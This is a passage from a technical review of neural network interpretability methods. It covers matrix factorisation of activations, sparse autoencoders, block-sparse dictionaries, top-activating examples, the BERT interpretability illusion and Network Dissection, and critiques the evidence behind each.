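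It is also unclear how much of the improvement on ImageNet comes from the new term. Bhusal and colleagues recommend a λ of about 10⁻⁵ for ImageNet, but in their test the average KL was 0.302 both at that value and at 10⁻²⁵, where the term is practically absent. Larger values made the KL worse, up to 1.87. At an exact minimum of the objective, raising λ can never raise the KL, so the algorithm must have stopped before reaching the minimum.

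On images of golf balls, computing the starting values for *U* and *W* from the activations, instead of choosing them at random, raised the deletion score from 0.39 to 0.92 and lowered the KL from 1.49 to 0.09. Some of FACE's lead over CRAFT may therefore come from its starting values and algorithm rather than its KL term. The term does seem to have some influence, because replacing it with two alternatives raised the average KL from 0.220 to 0.279 and 0.315. The evidence for it is better on CelebA, where λ was 10⁵ and the KL was a fifth of CRAFT's.

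### Head or fur

In the rabbit example, CRAFT ranked the head first and FACE ranked the fur on the body first, but they ranked different sets of concepts, so the disagreement doesn't necessarily show that the more plausible explanation was wrong. A ranking depends on how the factorisation divides the evidence. Suppose the head contributes 6 to the logit and the fur 4. A method that keeps the head as a single concept ranks it first, while one that splits it into ears and eyes, with 3 each, ranks the fur first for the same network.

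FACE's better insertion and deletion scores support its concepts in general, but they are averages over ten ImageNet classes that do not include rabbits. A direct test would remove the fur and the head from the same images and compare the effects. Bhusal and colleagues did not test whether people understand FACE's concepts, so matching the predictions more closely may have made the concepts harder to recognise.

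### Neuron groups in language models

Neurons in the feed-forward blocks of recent language models can have negative activations, which rules out plain NMF. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) lets the patterns contain negative values but keeps the amount of each pattern non-negative. It appeared at ACL 2026 as *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*.

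Each row of the table is a neuron and each column is a token. The method alternates between updating the patterns of neurons and the amount of each pattern in each token. It keeps only the largest entries of each pattern, so that each group contains few neurons. The amounts show directly which tokens each group applies to. Multiplying a pattern by the block's output weights gives the direction that the group adds to the residual stream.

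Shafran and colleagues tested the groups by steering: they strengthened a group during text generation and checked whether the text moved towards the group's concept. They prompted Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B with "I think that" and generated 112 texts per group, eight for each combination of seven strengths and two signs (positive and negative). GPT-4o-mini rated the texts for the concept and for fluency, and the researchers kept the result from the best setting for each group.

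The groups did better than SAE features in every layer tested. They often matched or beat difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activations for neutral sentences from the average for sentences about the concept. This is a strong result because, unlike the factorisation, difference-in-means requires researchers to specify the concept in advance.

The test's comparison with SAEs is limited in two ways. Shafran and colleagues compared all 100 groups from each factorisation with 100 random features from much larger public SAEs, which measures the average quality of the features but not how much of the model they cover. They also trained SAEs of the same size on the same data, but these were hard to train, and the researchers expect that better settings would improve them. The groups performed about as well as the public SAEs at recognising concepts in text.

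The groups also showed how neurons combine. In GPT-2, the groups for the seven days of the week shared a core of neurons, and each day's group also had neurons of its own. Strengthening the core raised the logits of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Strengthening one day's own neurons raised that day's logit by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered the other days' logits in 40 of 42 cases. A list of single neurons would not show this structure, because the core neurons would appear to respond to every day alike.

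### Single neurons or learned patterns

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested whether people find learned patterns easier to recognise than neurons. They recruited 481 people for three online experiments and analysed the answers of the 392 who completed them successfully. Each person saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or pattern, nine that did not, and two new images. They then chose the new image that belonged with the first nine, so guessing would be right half the time.

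For each of 80 neurons per network, the researchers took the 300 images that activated it most and used CRAFT to learn ten patterns from its layer's activations. They compared the neuron with the pattern that was most often strongest in those images.

| Experiment | Neurons | Learned patterns |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, with matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, with matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

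In the first experiment, people could choose the right image by its category alone. For example, if all the activating images show fish and the others show dogs, people can choose the fish without noticing what the neuron responds to. For the second and third experiments, the researchers therefore looked for contrasting images from the same or related categories. The advantage of learned patterns on ResNet50 then grew from about 5 to 9 percentage points. However, Colin and colleagues found that some trials were still too easy.

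The choice of units also affected which network looked more interpretable. ResNet50 and VGG16 did about equally well when the units were neurons, but ResNet50 did significantly better when they were learned patterns, probably because it spreads each pattern over more neurons. Earlier rankings of networks that used only neurons may therefore be misleading.

The advantage is moderate, since people also recognised most neurons. The experiments measured whether a pattern looks coherent, not whether it explains a decision. However, a separate check found that the learned patterns affected the output at least as much as the neurons did. The patterns came from images selected for one neuron, so the result may not hold for a dictionary learned from a whole layer.

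### Choosing the number of groups

More groups allow a closer reconstruction but take longer to read. With one group, NMF on the ear and snout example leaves 27% of the squared total unexplained, and the group's pattern is roughly (1, 0.7, 0.6), a blend that occurs at none of the four positions. With two groups the error is zero, and a third could only split or repeat a pattern. The right number of groups is not this clear for real activations.

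Bhusal and colleagues tried 5 to 50 concepts per class and found that the insertion and deletion scores improved quickly up to about 25 concepts and then levelled off. That number is a useful guide for similar image classifiers, but it probably depends on how varied the images are. Splitting a single GoogLeNet feature map into 143 groups would require storing more numbers than the original activations.

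Changing the number of groups, *r*, can also change every group, because NMF fits them all again, whereas PCA keeps its existing components when one is added. A concept that appears with ten NMF groups may split or disappear with eleven, so a concept that appears at several values of *r* is more trustworthy than one that appears at only one.

### Different solutions for the same activations

Even with a fixed number of groups, NMF may have several equally good answers. Suppose a layer has only two positions, with activations (4, 3, 3) and (2, 3, 6). The ear pattern (2, 1, 0) and the snout pattern (0, 1, 3) reproduce them exactly, with amounts of (2, 1) at the first position and (1, 2) at the second. The reconstruction is also exact if the two rows of activations serve as the patterns, but each pattern is then a mixture of ear and snout. Both answers give the same reconstruction error and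 the same network predictions, so neither measure can be used to choose between the answers.

The original example avoids this because some positions contain only an ear or only a snout. Its two-group solution is unique except for the order and scale of the patterns. Crops may help for the same reason, since a small crop is more likely than a whole image to contain only one thing.

The algorithm may also stop at a solution that is not the best. Fel and colleagues report little variation between runs of CRAFT but point out that nothing guarantees this. When FACE used computed rather than random starting values, its concepts for golf balls were more consistent across different samples of images (0.84 compared with 0.64). Shafran and colleagues used random starting values and did not compare alternatives. Repeating the factorisation with other starting values takes little computation and shows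 whether the result depends on them.

### Applying groups to new images

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* computes new groups for every image, because each set is meant to explain the network's behaviour on that image alone. Group numbers therefore don't correspond across images, so group 3 may be an ear in one image and grass in the next. Methods that learn shared patterns make groups correspond across images of the same class, but a "grass" concept for sheep and one for golf balls still come from separate factorisations and may differ.

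Shared patterns also fail on anything absent from the images used to find them. Suppose a new image has a position with activations (0, 4, 0), which is fur without an ear or a snout. The best fit with the two known patterns is 0.73 of the ear and 0.33 of the snout. A reader of these amounts would conclude that the position contains both, although it contains neither. The large leftover, 73% of the squared length of the activations at that position, is a sign of this error, so a summary of a new image should report the leftover next to the amounts.

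## Describing activations with a few dictionary features

Matrix factorisation might describe a class of images with 25 patterns, but those patterns can misdescribe anything that doesn't appear in the images. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns tens of thousands of patterns from millions of activation vectors of all kinds, then describes each new vector with only a few of them.

### How an SAE rewrites a vector

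An SAE takes the activation vector *x* at one position and works in three steps:

1. The encoder multiplies *x* by a table of learned weights *W* and adds a learned constant *b*, which gives one score per dictionary feature.
2. A sparsity rule σ sets most of the scores to zero. The results are the feature activations *z*.
3. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction *d* by its activation and adds up the results, plus a constant vector *c*.

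*z* = σ(*Wx* + *b*)

*x̂* = *z*₁*d*₁ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ + *c*

Training adjusts the weights, directions and constants to minimise the squared error ‖*x* − *x̂*‖². The number of features *m* is usually many times the number of activations in *x* because of the superposition hypothesis, which is that a network represents more concepts than it has channels by giving each concept its own direction. This works as long as few concepts are present at once.

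SAEs differ mainly in the sparsity rule:

- ReLU with a penalty sets negative scores to zero and adds λ times the sum of the activations to the training loss.
- TopK keeps the *k* highest scores for each vector.
- BatchTopK keeps the highest scores in a whole batch of vectors, *k* per vector on average. If *k* is 2 and two vectors have scores of (9, 8, 7) and (3, 1, 1), it keeps three features for the first vector and one for the second.
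- JumpReLU gives each feature a learned threshold and keeps any score above it unchanged.

Suppose a vector has two activations and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (3, 4) is exactly 5 times the third direction. The first two directions can also rebuild it, with feature activations of 3 and 4. TopK with *k* = 1 rules out this longer description, and the penalty discourages it because 3 + 4 is more than 5. However, with a penalty of λ = 2, the loss for the third feature alone is (5 − *z*)² + 2*z*, which is lowest at *z* = 4, so the SAE finds the right feature but underestimates its strength. The other three rules avoid this because they do not penalise the size of the feature activations.

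The choice of rule can greatly affect how many true directions are recovered. In a simpler version of their artificial test, Korznikov and colleagues made all 3,200 true directions equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered only 3 directions, even though it explained about 67% of the variance. They suggest that a hard limit on every vector leaves less room for training to settle on a different description. TopK also did best in the original test but missed more than half of the directions.

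### A short list from a long dictionary

An SAE with 65,536 features turns 4,096 activations into 65,536 scores, so the description is short only because the sparsity rule sets most scores to zero. If 50 features remain active, the summary lists those 50 features and their strengths.

The dictionary is too large to serve as a summary. It holds about 268 million numbers, and reading its labels at five seconds each would take about 91 hours. A reader needs only the entries for the features on the list. For longer texts, researchers can pool the lists over positions.

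The list's usefulness also depends on the accuracy of its labels. Karne tested features whose labels described content and that were active for both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. These features failed to activate for the same meaning in Serbian up to four times as often as in reworded English. This gap is partly due to the selection, since every feature had already been active for the English sentence. The selection does not explain why the features failed to activate for Serbian in Cyrillic script up to 1.35 times as often as for the same text in Latin script. The labels did not indicate that activation varied with language or script.

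### The cost in bits

One way to measure how much an SAE compresses is to count the bits needed to send its description to someone who already has the dictionary. Choosing one of 65,536 features takes 16 bits, because 2¹⁶ = 65,536. With another 8 bits for each feature's activation, 50 features take 50 × (16 + 8) = 1,200 bits. At 16 bits each, the original 4,096 activations take 65,536 bits, about 55 times as many.

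The order of the list carries no information, so a code that ignores it could save another 214 bits. The dictionary takes about 4.3 billion bits, but the sender transmits it only once, and the total savings exceed its size after about 67,000 tokens. The comparison still overstates the SAE's advantage, because the 1,200 bits reconstruct the activations only approximately.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed using this cost to choose between SAEs. According to the minimum description length principle, the best of several equally accurate descriptions is the shortest. For *L* active features, a dictionary of *D* features and *B* bits per activation, the cost is at most about

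*L* × (*B* + log₂ *D*).

They applied the formula to GPT-2, with 7 bits per activation.

| Description of one token | Active features | Dictionary size | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 768 (all) | None | 5,376 |
| A public SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One feature for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues give the last figure as 13,993, apparently because they multiplied *B* by log₂ *D* instead of adding them. The SAE still gives the shortest description, but the gap between it and the extremely sparse description is much smaller than they report. The SAE also explains only 93% of the variance, while the other two descriptions are exact.

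Under this formula, the sparsest description is not always the shortest, because reducing *L* without losing accuracy usually requires a larger dictionary, and then each feature takes more bits to identify. Ayonrinde and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and comparing SAEs that had the same reconstruction error. The shortest descriptions had an intermediate number of active features, which looked like pen strokes that several digits share. Sparser SAEs learned nearly complete digits, and denser ones learned small fragments. These SAEs described simple images rather than a network's activations, so the test does not show how many features are best for a language model.

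### How many features to keep

A longer list of features describes an activation more accurately but takes longer to read. Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026) measured this trade-off on CLIP in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*. Gains in accuracy slowed at about 12 to 16 active features for single image patches, and at about 32 to 64 for the vector that represents the whole image. They chose 12 and 64, which explained 91% and 95% of the variance.

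Whether explaining 91% of the variance is enough depends on the task. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gradually rounded off the activations of DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, and measured how well simple probes still worked. Performance at recognising and outlining objects hardly fell until the explained variance dropped to about 80%. Depth estimation needed about 90% explained variance to keep 95% of its accuracy. SAEs may need to explain more variance than these results suggest, because in GPT-2 their errors changed the output more than random errors of the same size.

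### Features that split or absorb one another

A wider dictionary can make each list shorter, but often by dividing concepts in unhelpful ways. Feature splitting occurs when an SAE replaces one general feature with several specific ones. Some splits are useful, such as separating two meanings of a word, but language-model SAEs can also make unhelpful ones, such as dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts.

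Ayonrinde and colleagues explain the cause using two concepts, A and B. An SAE can learn one feature for each and activate both when the concepts occur together. It can also learn three features, for A alone, B alone and the combination, so that only one is active at a time. The three-feature version always has fewer active features on average, so a sparsity penalty favours it even when the combination has no special meaning.

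Description length favours it only when A and B often occur together. The table gives the average number of bits needed to specify which features are active, assuming each concept occurs on 10% of tokens.

| Tokens with both concepts | Two features | Three features |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (coincidence) | 0.94 bits | 0.95 bits |
| 9% (nearly always together) | 0.94 bits | 0.60 bits |

Absorption is a related problem that occurs when one concept includes another. If "animal" occurs on 10% of tokens and "bird" on 2%, an SAE can activate both features for a bird, which gives an average of 0.12 active features per token. It can reduce this to 0.10 by building the animal part into the bird feature and leaving the animal feature inactive on birds. A researcher who searches for tokens that activate the animal feature will miss every bird, even though the feature's label and strongest examples look correct.

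Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest arranging features in a tree, so that "bird" can be active only if "animal" is. This always gives a shorter description than two separate features, but in the example it shortens the description only from 0.544 to 0.541 bits. Minimising description length therefore hardly discourages absorption here, while a sparsity penalty clearly encourages it.

### What the short list leaves out

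The remainder is the difference *x* − *x̂* between the original vector and the rebuilt one. It can be large even when the SAE explains most of the variance. If an SAE explains 91% of the variance, the length of the remainder is typically about 30% of the original vector's distance from the average, because √0.09 = 0.3.

Running the network on rebuilt activations discards the remainder and removes part of the model's ability. For some tasks the loss is small. Benou and Riklin Raviv trained a classifier on the features of CLIP's whole-image vector, 64 of which are active on average. It reached 78.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 80.2% for a linear classifier on the original activations. On Places365, a set of photographs of scenes, the figures were 54.5% and 55.1%. The loss seems larger for predicting text, judging by the comparison with a model trained on a tenth of the computing power.

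Researchers who want to change a single feature usually avoid this loss by adding the remainder back. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set the feature to a chosen value, rebuild the vector and add the original remainder, so the edit is the only change to the model's activations. But the remainder still influences the output, so a good result does not show that the listed features explain the model's behaviour.

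Little is known about what the remainder contains. In the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, the missing directions were mostly rare. The most common direction in the data was active on about one vector in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000. Missing a direction that rare adds almost nothing to the average error, so training only weakly favours learning a feature for it. If real models behave similarly, a short list will tend to omit unusual concepts, which may be the ones an auditor is looking for. Another part of the remainder may come from concepts that do not fit a single direction, which Fel and colleagues tried to capture with groups of directions.

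### SAEs on image patches

In a vision transformer, an SAE can describe each patch token separately, so every feature has its own heatmap. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested whether people could understand such features. They trained three types of SAE on the patch tokens of three vision models, using three sets of photographs, and scored the features as follows:

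1. Divide each image into a 4-by-4 grid and have one AI model describe each cell in words.
2. Show a language model the descriptions and the feature's activations for five images that activate it strongly, and ask what the feature detects.
3. Ask the language model to predict the activations in five other strongly activating images and five random ones.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

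For each type, the table shows the average over the nine combinations of model and photographs. Matching pursuit chooses features one at a time, picking each to explain the part of the activation that the earlier ones don't explain.

| Type of SAE | Active features | Variance explained | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 50% | 96% | 0.26 |
| TopK | 20% | 94% | 0.08 |
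| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 95% | 0.35 |

All three types rebuilt the activations well, but the highest correlation for any combination was only 0.43. Other common measures of SAE quality were mostly inconsistent with this score and with one another. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single measure can establish that a vision SAE is interpretable.

The results are weaker evidence against sparse descriptions than they seem. An SAE that keeps half or a fifth of its features active does not produce a short list, so only matching pursuit tests the idea properly. It had the highest average score. The method may also underestimate the features, because a verbal description of a grid cell can omit the detail that a feature detects. Randomly shuffling the descriptions reduced the score to about zero, so the score measures something real. It also correlated with the scores of human participants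 (0.62), but this comparison used only 14 images, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87.

A patch feature can also be easy to label but activate on the wrong patch. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, connected vision models to a language model and trained the connection so that the language model's existing SAE could rebuild the image tokens. This let them reuse the labels of text features for images. They checked how often the patch with the highest activation for an object's feature lay inside a box around that object. The rate was 93% with DINOv2, 70% with I-JEPA and 20% with CLIP. The test covered only features whose labels matched a visible object, so CLIP's features often matched something in the picture but were most active outside its box. Kravets and colleagues attribute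 this to CLIP's training, which rewards a good description of the whole image rather than of each patch.

### Linking patch features to image features

Benou and Riklin Raviv tried to show how features of image patches combine into features of the whole image. Their local-global SAE connects two SAEs with a table of weights called a bridge. On CLIP, the local SAE has 8,192 features for patches and the global SAE has 2,048 for the whole-image vector.

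The bridge first averages each local feature over all patches, which gives a vector *z̄*. It then predicts the global features from these averages:

predicted global features = ReLU(*Cz̄* + *b*)

The table *C* contains no negative numbers. It is 99.5% zeros, so each global feature has links to about 41 local ones on average. Suppose a "street" feature has a weight of 0.5 for cars and 0.8 for crossings, and *b* is −0.3. If the pooled activations are 2 for cars and 1 for crossings, the cars contribute 1 and the crossings 0.8, so the predicted activation is 1 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 1.5. The heatmaps of these two features show where the cars and crossings are in the image.

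Training has three stages. The first trains the two SAEs separately. The second keeps them fixed and trains the bridge to match the global features and rebuild the whole-image vector, with a penalty that keeps most weights at zero. The third alternately adjusts the local SAE and the bridge to suit each other. The finished bridge explained about 80% of the variance in the global features.

Benou and Riklin Raviv tested the links on Part-ImageNet, whose images have outlines of 40 parts, such as a bird's wing, from 11 broad categories. For each category they found the global feature that best matched it, and for each part the local feature that best matched its outline. They then checked whether the bridge linked each part to the right category. Precision is the share of links that are correct, recall is the share of correct links that the method finds, and *F*₁ combines the two.

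| Method (CLIP, BatchTopK) | Precision | Recall | *F*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned bridge | 0.897 | 0.889 | 0.893 |
| How often features occur together | 0.833 | 0.625 | 0.714 |
| Pointwise mutual information | 0.923 | 0.300 | 0.453 |

Pointwise mutual information measures how much more often two features occur together than chance would predict. The learned bridge found about 36 of the 40 correct links, compared with 25 for simple co-occurrence. With TopK instead of BatchTopK, the bridge's *F*₁ fell to 0.751, which was still higher than co-occurrence's 0.697. On DINOv2, the bridge also had the highest *F*₁ (0.741 compared with 0.526), although more of its links were wrong.

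Most of the advantage came from the third stage of training. Without it, the bridge's recall was 0.675, only slightly better than co-occurrence. The third stage changes the local features to make the global ones easier to predict, so the links partly reflect this training rather than CLIP's own organisation. The local SAE still reconstructed CLIP's activations as well as an ordinary SAE, which suggests the changes did not distort its description of them much.

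Benou and Riklin Raviv also compared three ways of pooling the local features over patches.

| Pooling rule | Precision | Recall | *F*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.897 | 0.889 | 0.893 |
| Maximum | 0.900 | 0.225 | 0.360 |
| Softmax-weighted mean | 1.000 | 0.525 | 0.689 |

The maximum found only 9 of the 40 links, and the softmax-weighted mean found 21, all correct. This may be because parts such as wings and car bodies cover many patches. The mean reflects this area, while the maximum gives the same value to a whole wing and to a single patch that resembles one. The training settings were the same as for the mean-pooled version, so the other two rules might do better with different settings.

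The system also lets users edit a feature in one part of an image. Switching off the local "snake body" feature inside the outline of a snake's body lowered the probability of the predicted class by 16.7 percentage points on average. Switching off random features had almost no effect, and editing outside the outlines had much less effect. These edits act through the bridge and a new classifier trained on the global features, so they show that this system uses its features as expected but do not test how CLIP itself would behave.

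In a survey, 32 people accepted the bridge's links as real parts of an object more often than they accepted links based on co-occurrence. Comparing local features with descriptions of individual patches instead of whole images also improved their names, making a licence-plate feature less likely to be labelled "car". However, this raised the number of correct names for the 40 known parts only from 15 to 18.

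### Simple methods that match or beat SAEs

The most practical objection to SAEs is that simpler methods often do the same jobs as well or better. *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, summarises the negative results. In one study with 113 text classification tasks, classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than those trained directly on the model's activations. In another comparison, four simpler methods, including logistic regression and asking a language model, detected concepts better than SAEs did.

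Steering gave a similar result. In the *AxBench* (2025) benchmark, a model must follow an instruction while working a given concept into its answer, and a language model rates the answer on both tasks and on fluency. Prompting the model to include the concept and fine-tuning it both worked better than strengthening an SAE feature.

Jørgensen and Hansen reply that the benchmark used poorly chosen features. They labelled features with human tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, because the existing labels came from language models. For each tag, such as "baseball", they looked for features that were active in posts with that tag and inactive in others. They removed features with little direct influence on the output, kept the 50 best matches and chose a separate steering strength for each. Steering with these features worked almost as well as LoRA, a common form of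 fine-tuning, but worse than prompting.

This shows that some SAE features are good controls, but not that a typical feature is. The method also needs labelled examples of the concept, which removes one of the main advantages of SAEs. If a researcher has such examples, training a classifier is simpler. The argument in *Position* avoids this problem, because nobody can train a classifier for a concept they haven't thought of. An SAE can list candidate concepts, as it did when pooled features suggested that one chatbot asked for clarification more often than others.

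Korznikov and colleagues tested partly random SAEs. The best of these explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for fully trained SAEs. Probes that used only a few features to recognise concepts scored 0.69 with the partly random SAEs and 0.72 with the fully trained ones. A list of features can therefore be useful even if its directions are largely arbitrary.

### Features with weak or unexpected effects

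A feature's label usually describes when the feature is active, which can differ from its effect on the model's output. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) strengthened features labelled as an AI's disclaimers about itself. This gave one model a contemplative tone and made another write as a collective "we". *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier studies in which the effect of steering varied between prompts and was sometimes the opposite of what was intended.

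Steering a feature can also have a far weaker effect than its ranking suggests. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared the coefficients that mark features as relevant to a task with the measured effects of steering those features. In four models, the typical coefficient was about 130 to 400 times as large as the effect. The coefficient and the effect had opposite signs for 21% to 50% of task-feature pairs, depending on the model. Attribution scores predicted the effects better, so at least part of the problem comes from how researchers select features rather than from the SAE.

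*Many Are My Names* (2026) argues that removing a feature can make it seem less important than it is. A language model may hold the same information at several tokens, each with its own features, so when a researcher removes the information from one token, the model may recover it from another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found something similar with three features. Suppressing any one of them did not impair performance on unrelated tasks, but suppressing all three turned the answers into placeholder text. This objection does not fully explain the results on discovery scores, which came from strengthening and weakening features rather than removing them.

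### Blocks of directions

Another reply is that SAEs use the wrong basic unit. A dictionary feature is a single direction that can only be more or less active, but some concepts vary in more than one way. For example, a curve in an image can point in any direction, and turning it through 360 degrees returns it to its starting position. If a network represents these orientations as points on a circle, an SAE needs a separate feature for each part of the circle, or 12 features if they are spaced 30 degrees apart. Fel, Kowal and Byun explain in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that SAEs capture such shapes but split them into many overlapping features, which researchers can regroup only with further analysis. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues more generally that the design of an SAE determines which concepts it can find.

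The block-sparse dictionaries of Fel and colleagues replace single directions with blocks of *b* directions. The encoder gives each block *g* a vector of coordinates *z*_g, which may be negative. The sparsity rule keeps the *k* blocks with the largest length ‖*z*_g‖, and the decoder adds up their contributions. A block with two directions can represent curves of every orientation. The length of *z*_g shows how strongly a curve is present, and its direction shows which way the curve points.

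Blocks also take fewer bits to identify than separate directions. Suppose a dictionary has 65,536 directions and a description uses 48 of them. Naming 48 separate directions takes about 565 bits. If the directions form 16,384 blocks of four, naming 12 blocks takes about 139 bits. The 48 coordinates take the same number of bits in both cases. But the 48 directions must come in fixed groups, so the blocks may leave a larger remainder.

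Fel and colleagues therefore measured the full description length, which covers the block identities, the coordinates, the remainder and each token's share of the dictionary. They required the descriptions to explain 80% or 90% of the variance, based on tests of how accurate they must be for different tasks. On DINOv3, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions for every dictionary size and number of active blocks they tried. The shortest descriptions used blocks of two to four directions. Blocks with room for 16 directions used only about three on average.

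On artificial data made from circles, spheres and similar shapes, the blocks recovered 93–97% of the variance of each shape, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. Such data suit blocks best, so this result shows that the method works when its assumption is true, but the evidence from real networks is more informative. In GoogLeNet, a single block stayed active for curves of every orientation, while individual neurons and SAE features each responded to a narrow range. In DINOv3, one block tracked how much sunlight fell on 12 different computer-generated objects as the sun's position changed.

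Blocks also detected ImageNet classes better than single directions did, and their heatmaps were up to five times as smooth. But these comparisons allowed as many active blocks as single directions, so blocks of four could use four times as many numbers as the SAE. Fel and colleagues did not test whether people understand blocks more easily. A list of blocks is shorter, but each entry needs a coloured map or a set of examples instead of one label and one strength. The results come from image models, and Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would suit language and video less well.

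## Summarising activations over a whole dataset

A label such as "dog snout" describes how a unit (a neuron, channel or dictionary feature) behaves on inputs in general, so a summary of one input cannot confirm it. One channel in the middle layer of GoogLeNet has 196 activations for one image and about 235 million for ImageNet's 1.2 million training images. Researchers summarise these activations as a few examples or a label for each unit, or as a map of a whole layer. These summaries describe what the unit or layer usually does, but don't explain any particular output.

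### Top-activating examples

The most common summary of a unit is a list of the inputs that activate it most. A researcher runs the network on a dataset, records the unit's highest activation for each input, sorts the inputs and looks at the top ten or so. If all ten show dog snouts, the researcher labels the unit "dog snout". For SAE features, a language model usually reads the examples and writes the label. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes one such method, which stores a feature's 1,000 strongest activations and picks 15 at random for the language model to read.

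The examples that activate a feature most strongly can differ from the rest. Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 tokens, of which the strongest 100 are in song titles and the other 9,900 are in various quotations. The top ten examples show only song titles. If the researcher instead ranks the active tokens by activation, divides them into five equal groups and picks two at random from each, there is a 90% chance that no song title appears. The label "quotations" would then fit 99% of the active tokens but miss what activates the feature most. A good set of examples therefore needs both the top activations and a sample from across the range.

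Top examples also give only correlational evidence, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out. If every top image shows noodles in a bowl, the list doesn't reveal whether the unit responds to the noodles or the bowl.

### A neuron with three apparent meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that a unit's apparent meaning can depend on the dataset. BERT is an early language model, and researchers often represent a sentence by the 768 numbers that its last layer produces for a special token in front of the text. Bolukbasi and colleagues treated each number as a neuron and looked for the sentences that activated it most in four collections of text. Three of the lists for neuron 221 had little in common:

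- Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs.
- Among passages from Wikipedia, they began with a date and described an event.
- Among sentences from novels, they described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

Each list looks convincing by itself. To measure how common such patterns are, two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were top examples or a random selection. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 14% of the sets of randomly selected sentences. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Random directions in activation space seemed as meaningful as neurons, with patterns in 82% of their sets.

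The illusion arises partly from how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be neighbours with something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region of activation space, so the furthest sentences differ between datasets. A few unusual sentences rank in the top ten for many directions. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the others filled 48% of all top-ten places, but the illusion remained when the researchers left these out.

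BERT's neurons may still carry some general meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common across the groups. This happened in all four collections for 1.9% of neuron-word pairs. If the order of the groups were random, it would happen for about one pair in 13 million. The test uses the full range of activations, while a top-ten list leaves most of them out.

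### Testing labels beyond the top examples

Some evidence favours labelling a neuron from its top examples, the inputs that activate it most. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), these labels predicted the neuron's activations better than labels written from random examples (scores of 0.240 versus 0.149 for neurons that respond to text). But the test inputs also came from each neuron's top 20 examples, so the result provides little evidence about how well the labels predict weaker activations or activations on other data.

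*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) drew ten texts at random from the 100 that most strongly activate a feature, had a language model explain the feature from them, and repeated this five times to see how much the explanation and its score changed. It found that such choices dominate the variation in label scores. The choice of text collection also determined which features could be scored.

Another approach is to show the labelling model more than the top examples. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) pairs images that strongly activate a visual feature with images that barely activate it, and asks the model what distinguishes them. A second version shows the model two reconstructions of the same image, one with the feature turned down and one with it turned up. This comes closer to testing cause and effect, because only the feature's activation changes between the two.

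Labels can also fail on new data, as they did on Karne's Serbian sentences. In a 62-layer model, the gap in failure rates between Serbian and English grew with depth. At layer 16, features with content labels failed to activate for 14.8% of reworded English sentences and 21.0% of Serbian ones. At layer 53, the figures were 7.3% and 30.1%. The late features therefore looked the most reliable in English but were the least reliable in Serbian. Karne checked a sample of them by hand and found the labels largely accurate for the features' own top examples, so rereading those examples would not have exposed the problem. Drawing the examples from several languages might expose it.

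Random directions are a useful control after the BERT result, and *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) includes them. It maps the SAE features of a model trained on patients' disease histories, writes rules for when each feature is active, and scores the rules on held-out data. Random directions were also associated with many medical contexts, but their rules had a lower median score than the SAE's, at 0.220, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

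### Comparing channels with labelled regions

A person who looks for any pattern at all in ten examples will often find one. Network Dissection, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced, avoids this by fixing the possible labels in advance:

1. Collect images in which people have marked the pixels that belong to each concept. The researchers combined several datasets into one called Broden, with 1,197 concepts such as objects, parts, textures and colours.
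2. Run the network on all the images and find the level that a channel exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. On a 14-by-14 grid, this is about one position per image on average.
3. Enlarge the channel's activations to the size of each image and mark the pixels above that level.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that lie in both the marked area and the labelled region, and divide by the pixels that lie in at least one of them. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU), computed over the whole dataset.
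5. Label the channel with the concept that has the highest IoU, provided it is above 0.04.

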